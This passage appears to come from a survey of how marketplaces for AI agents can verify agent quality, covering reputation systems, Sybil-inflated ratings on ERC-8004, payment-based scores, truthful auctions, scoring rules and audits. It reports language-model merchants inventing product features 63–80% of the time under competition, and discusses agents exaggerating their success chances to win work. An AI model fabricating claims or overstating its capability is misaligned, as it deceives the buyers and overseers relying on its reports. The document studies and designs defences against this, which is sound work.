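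New AI agents could pay their dues by charging lower fees. Suppose an owner can make $100 from bad work before the agent's ratings reflect it. If every new agent has to give up $100 in fees before it can charge the normal price, the owner gains nothing by starting again under a new name. An entry fee of $100 would have the same effect, but it would keep out owners who expect to earn less than that. Paying for an attestation also discourages owners from changing names, and unlike an entry fee, it buys information about the agent.

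Friedman and Resnick suggest another solution, in which a certificate provider gives each person only one identifier per market, without revealing who they are. An owner may have good reasons to run several agents, so a marketplace would have to attach the identifier to the owner instead of the agent. Even with a lasting identity, an agent may still bluff when the fee is worth more to it than the trust it could lose, as in the Confidence Game.

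### References that an agent carries

A newcomer to one market may have satisfied customers elsewhere. In FIRE, an agent asks each customer for a signed rating after a job, stores it, and shows it to later customers. Huynh and colleagues call this certified reputation. Like an attestation, the rating is a signed statement by someone other than the delegate. But it describes real work instead of a standard test, and the jobs behind two ratings may differ greatly in difficulty.

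References also save the delegator from having to find past customers. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) point out that ordinary witness reports depend on self-interested agents being willing to share their experience. With certified reputation, the agent that wants the work collects the reports itself.

Huynh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 providers and 500 customers in each group. Customers could gain or lose up to 10 points from each job. On their first job, customers who could see references gained 1.5 points more than those who relied only on their own experience and other customers' reports. They stayed ahead for the first 44 jobs. After that, the two groups did about equally well, and the group with references occasionally fell slightly behind. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to providers showing only their best ratings.

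Letting agents choose which references to show favours inconsistent agents. In the simulation, the quality of an ordinary provider's work had a standard deviation of 2 points, while a good provider's had a standard deviation of 1 point. If each showed its best 10 references out of 100, the ordinary provider would look about 3.5 points better than it was, and the good one only about 1.7 points better. An ordinary provider with a true average of 4 could look better than a good one with a true average of 5.5.

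Delegators can allow for this by giving references little weight, as FIRE does, but then an agent with an honest set of references benefits less from them. Customers could instead post their ratings in a public record, so the agent can't hide the bad ones. The record is complete only if real customers post their ratings, and in the simulation, everyone was assumed to report honestly.

### The ratings on ERC-8004

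Anyone can post a rating in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry by paying a network fee. Xiong and colleagues collected all 155,300 ratings posted by 13 May 2026 on three blockchains. To find Sybil identities, meaning multiple false identities run by one party, they traced the first money each reviewer's wallet had received and flagged reviewers whose wallets shared an original funder.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
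|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents affected by flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
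| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the ratings. Removing flagged ratings left most rated agents on that chain and on Base with no reputation. Among agents that still had valid ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base.

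A platform might set up wallets for many honest customers, so a shared funder doesn't prove fraud. But reviewers in the largest groups moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels. Xiong and colleagues think this looks more like automated rating than independent opinion.

Most ratings also lack any sign that the reviewer had used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100%, depending on the blockchain, came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some customers might have paid without attaching proof, so the researchers checked whether reviewers on Base had made the kind of payment used by x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services automatically. At least 93.8% of these reviewers had made none during the study. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but they can get around the rule by using a new wallet.

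The registry's summary function takes a plain average, which makes manipulation easy. The standard does not limit scores to a range such as 0 to 100, so one extreme value can outweigh any number of honest ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

Limiting scores to 100 would stop that attack, but not a series of false top ratings. An agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. An agent with two ratings averaging 85, for example, needs one. One such rating was also enough for the median agent on each blockchain, so the median cost of manipulation was the fee for a single rating.

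Even honest ratings would be hard to average because they measure different things. Some reviewers used a scale from 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. An attestation avoids this confusion by naming the test and the marking rule.

The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, but that was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. The study did not measure whether false ratings led anyone to choose a worse agent.

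Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, proof of a real transaction, and a limit on the influence of reviewers with a common funder. They also suggest replacing the average with a median, which an attacker can fully control only by supplying about half of the ratings. On Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 93% of the ratings, a median would help little without the other changes.

### Ratings weighted by payments

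False reviews cost more if a reviewer's influence depends on real spending. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) calculates ratings from payments alone. The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most of these payments.

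Anduin scores an unfamiliar provider through customers who share a provider with the buyer. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4, and another customer has paid the same service $8 and an extraction agent $8. This links the buyer to the extraction agent by a route through the translation service and the other customer. In the simplest version, the route adds at most $4, the smallest payment along it, to the agent's score. The version that did best in the tests raises the limit set by the buyer's own payment when several linked customers have used the agent.

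An attacker can create fake customers that pay its own agent, and it gets that money back. But to create a route, the fake customers must also pay a provider the buyer already uses, and the attacker loses that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that the score cannot exceed the amount the attacker loses on these payments, however many identities it creates.

The paper tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a new provider. For each buyer, it checked whether the rating had ranked that provider first out of an average of 381 candidates. It also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to be ranked first.

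| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost to rank first for all 813 buyers | Cost to rank first for the 79 biggest spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $53 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $5,490 |

Anduin predicted the next choice no better than a simple count of shared customers, but attacking it cost 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, was 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. An attacker that could capture more than a fifth of similar spending, at little cost to itself, would still profit. Targeting only the biggest buyer would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

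The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by first running a cheap, honest service that the buyer comes to use. The attacker's false customers could then pay that service without the attacker losing any money.

A payment shows that a buyer chose a provider, but it doesn't show that the work was good. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and in those cases the buyer may have been disappointed and left. Counting the days on which a buyer paid worked better, and for 25.5% of buyers it ranked first the provider they chose next. But this test only measured how well the count predicted buyers' choices, so it doesn't show whether the providers they chose were good.

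Anduin also can't rate providers for a buyer with no payment history, and it can't rate a new provider until a linked customer has paid that provider. Repeat business was rare too, with only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period paying anyone in the following 30 days.

### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

A marketplace may see complaints without being able to tell which are justified. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation and tested it on language models acting as merchants, which wrote product listings and could invent features to win sales. Even when told to be honest, the models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80% under competitive pressure.

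Yang and colleagues' penalty lowers a seller's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

where *D* is the share of buyers who complain and *c* sets the overall strength. The threshold τ protects honest sellers, who also get some mistaken complaints. With τ at 7.5%, a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing, while one with a 30% rate pays for the 22.5 points above the threshold. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because the model assumes that buyers check their claims less carefully and so complain less often about each lie.

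Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a constant penalty with no threshold and 96% under three established reputation rules. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models tested, although those models are now old.

But losing reputation alone barely changed how often merchants lied. They became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a short note after each drop in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. When the merchants kept that lesson for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. A marketplace can impose the penalty, but the merchant's owner decides what goes into its prompt. The merchants in the comparison of overall results also received the note.

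For extraction agents, the method depends on customers noticing wrong figures. Suppose an agent gets 20% of reports wrong, and 5% of customers with correct reports complain by mistake. If customers notice 30% of the errors, the complaint rate is 10%, and the agent loses reputation. If they notice only 10% of the errors, the complaint rate is 6%, and the agent keeps its reputation. Yang and colleagues likewise find that the penalty fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. In such a market, a test with known answers is much more useful.

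### One score or one for each skill

A good record in one kind of work can win an agent jobs of another kind that it does badly. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each skill, including how strictly the work was checked. In its example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and experts checked the audits.

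If a customer needs a security audit, a single overall score favours the first agent, while separate records favour the second, even if the first has also passed ten audits checked by automated scanners. The system could still give the first agent a less important audit, have an expert check it, and let the agent build a record from there. It could also require a larger deposit from an agent with little evidence of the skill.

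Separate records are more relevant but contain less evidence. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for the first agent's debugging score and about 6.5 for the second agent's audit score. Chishti and colleagues have not tested their proposal and leave open how to measure a check's strictness and how new agents should get their first jobs.

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) warns that separate scores for each skill do not always help. If agents are not specialised, choosing the agent with the best overall record is hard to beat. A router that lacks evidence about one skill can use evidence from related skills, but this can introduce bias. An attester doesn't have to wait for customers to request a rare skill, because it can set as many tasks of that kind as its budget allows.

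### Claims, ratings and grades in one market

eBay's market for baseball cards combined sellers' claims, customer ratings and outside grading. A card's value depends heavily on its condition, which buyers can't judge well from a photograph. For $6 to $20, an owner could have a grading company rate the card from 1 to 10 and seal it in a plastic case with a serial number. The case also solves the binding problem, because it ties the grade to one particular card and, unlike an agent, the card can't change afterwards.

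In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2006) followed 1,124 auctions in 2001, about a third of them for ungraded cards. Buyers paid 33% more for ungraded cards with a claimed condition of 9, and 51% more for those with a claimed 10, than for those with a claim below 9.

To find out whether the claims were true, the researchers bought 107 ungraded cards, half from the sellers with the highest claims and half from sellers with moderate claims or none, and had those that arrived in time graded. Genuine cards received almost the same average grade in both groups, 7.30 for the high claims and 7.37 for the others. But 11 purchases were frauds (the card was counterfeit or never arrived), and nine of these came from the group with high claims. With frauds counted as 0, the averages were 6.06 for the high claims and 7.05 for the others, so buyers who trusted high claims paid more for lower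 quality on average.

Seller ratings worked better, but only for detecting fraud. Jin and Kato found that sellers with higher ratings were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all. Among genuine cards, however, ratings were unrelated to quality. Most feedback was about whether the transaction had gone smoothly, and eBay combined all of a person's past purchases and sales into one score. Similarly, an extraction agent could earn good ratings for fast, complete reports without its figures being any more accurate.

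Some sellers exploited the rating system directly. One completed seven auctions honestly and waited until eBay's records no longer showed what had been sold. The seller then defrauded the buyers in 25 of the next 27 auctions, all within a week, and abandoned the account.

Good ratings still had some value to sellers. Jin and Kato found that good ratings made a sale more likely but did not raise the price. But in *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) found that buyers were willing to pay an established dealer 8.1% more for matched lots of vintage postcards when he sold under his usual name than when he sold under new ones.

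Buyers trusted professional grades far more than sellers' claims. In May 2001, one popular card sold for about $1,450 with a grade of 10, while ungraded copies that sellers claimed were a 10 averaged $94. The study can't show how accurate the grades were, because it used them as its measure of true quality. But *Consumer frauds and the uninformed*, an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that frauds based on false claims did not occur in the graded market.

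Jin, List and Kato (2010) found in *That's News to Me! Information Revelation in Professional Certification Markets* that certificates from the first grading company gave inexperienced traders new information but gave experienced dealers little. A delegator that has used the same agents for years is in a similar position to those dealers.

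## Can payment rules make agents report their quality truthfully?

A payment rule changes what an agent's owner earns from a false claim, so the delegator can keep choosing agents by their self-reported scores. Attestation and reputation instead give the delegator evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Payments that depend on the result can make owners report quality truthfully, under some demanding assumptions. The auctions that make bidders honest about their costs don't make them honest about quality.

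### Why an auction reveals costs but not quality

Suppose three agents would all do a job perfectly, at costs of 3, 4 and 6. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, each agent states its cost, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the delegator pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the cheapest agent wins and receives 4. It would still receive 4 if it bid 3.5, and it would lose the job if it bid 5. The agent with a cost of 4 could win by bidding 2, but it would receive only 3 and lose 1. No agent gains by misstating its cost, because its bid determines whether it wins but not how much it receives for winning.

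Now suppose agents can fail and a success is worth 10 to the delegator. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 3, for an average surplus of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. Agent B succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 1, for an average surplus of 5, so the job should go to A.

The obvious way to extend the auction is to ask each agent for its chance of success as well as its cost, and to pay the winner the value it claims to provide minus the surplus available without it. If both agents are honest, A receives 9 − 5 = 4 and makes a profit of 1. But if B claims a chance of 0.95, it wins with a claimed surplus of 8.5, receives 9.5 − 6 = 3.5 and makes a profit of 2.5. If it claimed certain success, its profit would be 3.

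Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, trace the problem to a difference between cost and quality. An agent's cost affects only how much the agent wants the job, whereas its chance of success affects what the delegator gets. In the extended auction, B's claim raises B's payment, while the delegator bears the loss if B fails.

### Paying for results

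Porter and colleagues solve this by replacing the claimed chance of success with the actual result. The winner receives the full 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. In both cases, the delegator subtracts the surplus it could have had without the winner.

| | A wins honestly | B wins by claiming 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus available without the winner | 5 | 6 |
| Payment after a success | 5 | 4 |
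| Payment after a failure | −5 | −6 |
| Average payment | 4 | 0 |
| Cost of the work | 3 | 1 |
| Average profit | 1 | −1 |

In general, if a success is worth *V*, an agent with chance of success *p* and cost *c* makes an average profit of *Vp* − *c* − *H* when it wins, where *H* is the highest surplus any other agent reports. The agent's own report isn't in this formula, so it can only affect whether the agent wins. Winning is profitable on average exactly when the agent's true surplus, *Vp* − *c*, is greater than *H*. An honest report makes the agent win in those cases and lose in the others, whatever the other agents report.

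The delegator ends up with *H* whether the job succeeds or fails. If A succeeds, the delegator gets work worth 10 and pays 5. If A fails, the delegator gets no useful work but receives 5 from A. If B sincerely believed its chance of success was 0.95, it would win the job but lose 1 on average, and the delegator would still get 6. This is useful because most language models overestimate their own success. The agent's owner bears the loss from its overconfidence, and so has a reason to measure the agent before bidding.

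Porter and colleagues add that their results still hold if agents can save money by skipping the work. An attestation does not protect against this, because a good test result does not make an agent work carefully afterward.

The rule identifies the best agent for the job, but it doesn't necessarily reveal any agent's quality. A could report certain success and a cost of 4 instead of a 0.9 chance of success and a cost of 3. Its reported surplus would still be 6, so neither the choice nor the payments would change. Another delegator therefore couldn't rely on the reported chance of success as a quality score.

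Whether the rule works also depends on how the delegator values reliability. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, prove that paying agents after checking their execution leads to the best allocation if and only if valuations are multilinear, meaning that value changes at a constant rate as one agent's chance of success rises and the others' stay fixed. A delegator that gave extra value to any agent with a chance of success above 0.9 would break this condition.

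### Fines, risk and disputed results

The payment rule works only if owners actually pay when their agents fail. If B's owner could refuse to pay the fine of 6, B's false claim would earn it 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4 on average. Porter and colleagues note that when work costs nothing, agents will claim they are certain to succeed under any rule that never requires them to pay. A delegator therefore needs a deposit before the work starts, especially if an owner can abandon one identity and return under another.

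The fines can be large compared with the profit. A makes 2 when it succeeds and loses 8 when it fails. Over ten independent jobs, it has a 26% chance of making no profit, including a 7% chance of losing money. Over 1,000 jobs, its profit would average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 95. A large owner can treat the fines as a normal business risk, but a newcomer with few jobs may not be able to.

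The theory assumes that owners care only about average profit. An owner who dislikes risk would turn down jobs with a small average profit and a chance of a large loss, and could do so by understating the agent's surplus. If A's owner did this, B might win the job even though A was better.

Porter and colleagues explain that a delegator can scale payments up or down if it can verify costs after the work, which allows smaller stakes. For instance, the delegator could reimburse A's verified cost of 3 and pass on only a tenth of the profit or loss. A would gain 0.2 after a success and lose 0.8 after a failure, and would still do best by reporting honestly.

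Both sides must also agree on whether the job succeeded. A delegator saves 10 by reporting a success as a failure, so a neutral party may have to judge the work. The two sides can also disagree sincerely. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a film company and a contractor that considers its images good enough for a feature film when the company does not. The contractor's honest estimate of its own success is then a poor guide to whether the company will be satisfied.

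Ramchurn and colleagues therefore ask every agent to estimate every other agent's chance of success, and combine the estimates. This gives agents a reason to understate their rivals' chances. In one of their examples, the work costs nothing and a success is worth 1. If every agent reports honestly, the first agent has a combined score of 0.7 and the second has 0.8. If the first agent instead claims that the second will certainly fail, it wins the job and its expected profit rises from 0 to 0.1.

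The proposed remedy is to make the losers' payments also depend on the result, so that every agent benefits when the best one wins. In a similar example with two agents, each receives 0.4 if the job succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, whichever agent did the work. Losers must therefore accept the risk of being fined for another agent's failure.

Chains of delegation can also make the delegator lose money. Suppose a financial summary is worth 10, and only one agent can extract the figures and only one other agent can write the text. If either agent is missing, the delegator gets nothing, so each can demand close to 10, and the delegator may pay nearly 20. Porter and colleagues prove that in such cases no mechanism can always assign the work efficiently, keep every agent honest and willing to take part, and protect the delegator from a loss. The same is true when one task can start only after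 another has succeeded.

### Scoring a forecast that also wins the job

A delegator could instead treat an agent's claim as a forecast and pay the agent based on its accuracy. A scoring rule calculates the payment from the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if an honest forecast earns the highest average payment.

The Brier score, for example, imposes a penalty of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If B forecasts its true chance of 0.6, its average penalty is 0.24. If it forecasts 0.95, its average penalty is 0.3625. The difference is the square of the exaggeration, 0.35² = 0.1225. B therefore has no reason to exaggerate if the score is its only incentive. But if winning the job is worth more than 0.1225 to B, and the higher forecast wins it, B will exaggerate.

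Lovén and Tarkoma analyse this conflict in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026). In their running example, the delegator wants to approve agents whose true chance of success is at least 0.4, and approval is worth as much to an agent as a 0.09 reduction in its Brier penalty. If the delegator approved every forecast of 0.4 or more, agents with a true chance as low as 0.1 would forecast 0.4, because exaggerating by 0.3 raises the expected penalty by 0.09.

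The delegator can raise the approval threshold to 0.7. An agent with a true quality of 0.4 then gains just enough from approval to make forecasting 0.7 worthwhile, and weaker agents do not. The delegator therefore approves only the agents it wanted, those at 0.4 or above, but every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 forecasts 0.7 instead of its true quality. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no approval rule can perfectly separate good agents from bad ones while also keeping these scored forecasts honest.

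A raised bar is less useful to a router that has to choose the best of several agents, because the router can't rank agents that all forecast 0.7. To set the bar, it also has to know what a job is worth to each agent's owner. If approval were worth 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents with a true chance as low as 0.3 would pass. If it were worth more than 0.36, no bar would work, because an agent with a true chance just under 0.4 would gain even by forecasting certain success. The router also can't easily detect small exaggerations from results alone.

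Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows how to get honest reports from a forecaster whose interest in the decision is known. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. The mayor can adjust the payment to account for the forecaster's benefit from each decision, so that payment and benefit together work like a proper scoring rule. If the mayor knows the benefit only approximately, the forecaster may still misreport, but Boutilier derives limits on how much.

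For an agent, this means charging the owner what winning the job is worth, which may include future business and publicity as well as the fee. Risk also complicates this, since *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral forecaster may not be proper for a risk-averse one.

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing the outcome. If nobody learns the right answer, a delegator can give several agents the same question and pay them according to how their answers compare, a method called peer prediction. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that estimates how agents' answers are related and keeps honest work worthwhile with high probability. It assumes that agents care only about the current round's payment and that each expects the others to be honest.

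Even when such payments encourage honesty, they may be poor measures of quality. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested several rules on simulated and real data from students grading each other's work. Most existing rules did not reliably give better graders higher rewards, and the rules that measured quality best were also very easy to manipulate. AI agents built on the same model may also agree on a wrong answer, as attesters can.

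### Two auctions for language models

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts payment by results to a market in which model providers compete for individual requests. In its mechanism, EA-RAM, each provider reports its cost and its estimate of the chance that the buyer will accept its answer. The router picks the provider with the highest reported surplus, and an automatic evaluator judges the answer. The winner receives the value of the request only if the evaluator accepts the answer, but pays an amount equal to the runner-up's surplus either way.

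The router needs no prior information about the models' quality, but it needs a way to judge finished answers. It must also commit to an evaluator before the bidding, so that it cannot change the standard to avoid paying.

Providers do best by bidding the surplus they expect given the evaluator's likely verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts half of all failures. A's chance of acceptance rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and B's rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If both bid honestly, A now bids 6.5 and B bids 7, so B wins and the delegator's average gain falls from 5 to 4.5.

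Chen and colleagues prove that the loss of total surplus is at most proportional to the size of the evaluator's and providers' errors. Providers expect at least to break even, but only by their own estimates. The buyer is protected if the runner-up's surplus is large enough to absorb the evaluator's errors, or if the evaluator is strict enough on average. The proof that providers report honestly also assumes that they are indifferent to risk, and that a provider learns nothing new from rivals' bids about how the evaluator will judge its answer. Providers would put money aside to cover fines.

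The researchers tested EA-RAM on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to questions from six benchmarks. They scored each router from 0 to 1 on its average quality over a range of prices. EA-RAM beat five other routers on every benchmark, but its lead over the best of them was only 0.0003 to 0.03. Small neural networks trained on past answers produced the bids, and none of the bids was deliberately false. The experiment shows that the auction can route well when bids are sincere. It did not test whether the auction makes agents bid honestly, so that claim depends on the proof.

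EA-RAM also sends every request to every provider, because providers need to see it before bidding. A delegator with a confidential report might not want to show it to providers it doesn't hire.

*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a mechanism for assigning the linked tasks of a larger job. Providers report only their cost per unit of work, and STAR treats the list of providers capable of each task as public knowledge. It also accounts for savings when a provider handles two linked tasks and can reuse text it has already processed.

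STAR never gives a provider more work for reporting a higher cost. It pays for each unit of work at the highest cost the provider could have reported and still been given that unit. Honest reporting is therefore best whatever the other providers do, and an honest provider always covers its costs, so STAR needs no fines. STAR also minimises the user's expected payment if the providers' costs are independent and each is drawn from a known distribution that meets a standard condition.

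In synthetic tests, using this knowledge of cost distributions cut payments compared with an equally truthful version that ranked providers by reported cost alone. The saving was 1.5% to 3.3% when costs were spread evenly within each provider's range, and 22% to 31% when the distributions differed strongly in shape.

STAR's guarantees don't cover quality. If A and B were both on the list for a single task and had the same cost distribution, B would win with its cost of 1 and be paid 3. The delegator would gain 3 on average, compared with 5 under payment by results. If only A were on the list, it would have no competition and be paid the highest cost in its known range. The outcome therefore depends on who draws up the list. If providers could add themselves, they could overstate their quality at that step instead, whereas an attester could test each provider before listing it.

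| Mechanism | What agents report | What the delegator must know about quality | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | Own chance of success and cost | Whether the finished job succeeded | The winner pays a fine |
| Ramchurn and colleagues | Every agent's chance of success, and own cost | Whether the finished job succeeded | Losers may pay fines too |
| EA-RAM | Chance of acceptance and cost | How to judge a finished answer | The winner pays a fine |
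| STAR | Cost only | Which agents can do each task | The payment stays the same |

### Random audits

Checking every result can cost nearly as much as doing the work, but a delegator can check fewer results if it raises the fine. Suppose it checks one job in ten, chosen at random after the agent has finished. To keep A's average payment at 4, it could fine A 95 for every job it finds to be wrong and pay A 5 for every other job. B would still lose 1 on average by making its false claim. But A would risk a fine of 95 on a job that earns it an average profit of 1.

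A delegator can also audit the claim itself. Suppose an owner gains *G* from an overstated score if nobody checks it and loses *F* if an audit exposes it. With an audit chance of *a*, the owner earns (1 − *a*)*G* − *aF* on average by overstating. Overstating is not profitable on average when *a* is at least *G*/(*G* + *F*). For a gain of 2 and a penalty of 50, this minimum audit chance is 2/52, or about 3.8%.

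The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a false score. If audits catch only half of false scores, the chance of an audit has to double to 7.7%. Large overstatements are easy to detect, but small ones need much longer tests. Suppose an auditor gave each agent 20 tasks and rejected its claim if it succeeded at 15 or fewer. The auditor would catch 95% of agents that claimed 0.95 when the truth was 0.60, and would wrongly accuse only about 0.3% of agents whose claim of 0.95 was true.

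The gain *G* has to include the extra earnings from all the work the claim brings in. If an inflated score earns an extra 2 on each of 1,000 jobs before anyone audits it, *G* is 2,000. With a penalty of 50, the audit chance would have to be 98%. The delegator must also keep auditing when it finds nothing wrong, because owners have reason to overstate again once they expect the audits to stop.

In a 1979 economic model by Robert Townsend, a lender can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an inspection. In the best contract without random inspections, the borrower repays a fixed amount, and the lender inspects only when the borrower reports being unable to pay. The lender thus pays to check only claims that would benefit the borrower if false, which for AI agents are claims of high scores.

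In 2014, Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied a problem even closer to delegation. Several candidates want the same prize, and the person awarding it can check any candidate's claim for a fee but cannot use payments or fines. Under the best rule, that person chooses a favoured candidate and a threshold. The favoured candidate wins without a check unless another candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold. In that case, the person checks the candidate whose claimed value minus checking cost is highest, and that candidate wins if the claim is true.

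A delegator could apply this rule by favouring an agent it already uses and paying to test a rival only when the rival claims to be better by enough to justify the cost. A rival that overstated its score would gain nothing, because it would have to pass the test before getting any work. The model assumes that checks are perfect and that candidates know their own value, so an overconfident agent could still waste the delegator's money on a test.

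A short test may rule out large lies but miss small ones. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont examined this kind of partial verification in 1986. Suppose the test lets each agent overstate its score by up to 0.1, and the delegator wants agents that score at least 0.8. If the delegator approves claims of 0.8 or more, agents with true scores as low as 0.7 will get through. If it requires claims of at least 0.9, all the agents it wants can pass and no others can, but those with true scores below 0.9 have to exaggerate. As with Lovén and Tarkoma's raised bar, the delegator chooses better by allowing for exaggeration than by insisting on honest claims.

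### Testing a sample of claims

A marketplace can combine attestation with payment rules by testing only some of the agents it lists. Each owner puts down a deposit and predicts the agent's score on a named test. The prediction has to name the test because nobody can disprove a bare quality score of 0.95. Before any agent gets work based on these predictions, an attester tests a random sample of the agents and signs their scores. Owners whose predictions fail lose their deposits.

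Suppose the marketplace lists 1,000 agents, a test costs $500, and an owner would earn $2,000 over three months by overstating an agent's score. Owners could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money they deposit. If tests always expose false claims, the costs for the three months are as follows.

| Deposit per agent | Share of claims tested | Cost of tests | Cost of tying up deposits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
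| None | 100% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| $2,000 | 50% | $250,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| $4,000 | 33% | $167,000 | $100,000 | $267,000 |
| $10,000 | 17% | $83,000 | $250,000 | $333,000 |
| $50,000 | 3.8% | $19,000 | $1,250,000 | $1,269,000 |

A large deposit reduces the need for audits but can cost owners more than a test would. In this example, the cheapest arrangement tests about a third of claims and cuts total cost by nearly half compared with testing every agent, provided the attester is honest.

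Sampling is harder on owners who make sincere mistakes, since an owner who trusts an overconfident agent's own estimate could lose $4,000. To protect these owners, the marketplace could take the deposit only when the result falls well below the claim, for example by more than 5 points on a 400-task test. But owners would then learn that they could safely add a few points to their claims, and the router would have to allow for that when comparing those claims with the signed scores.
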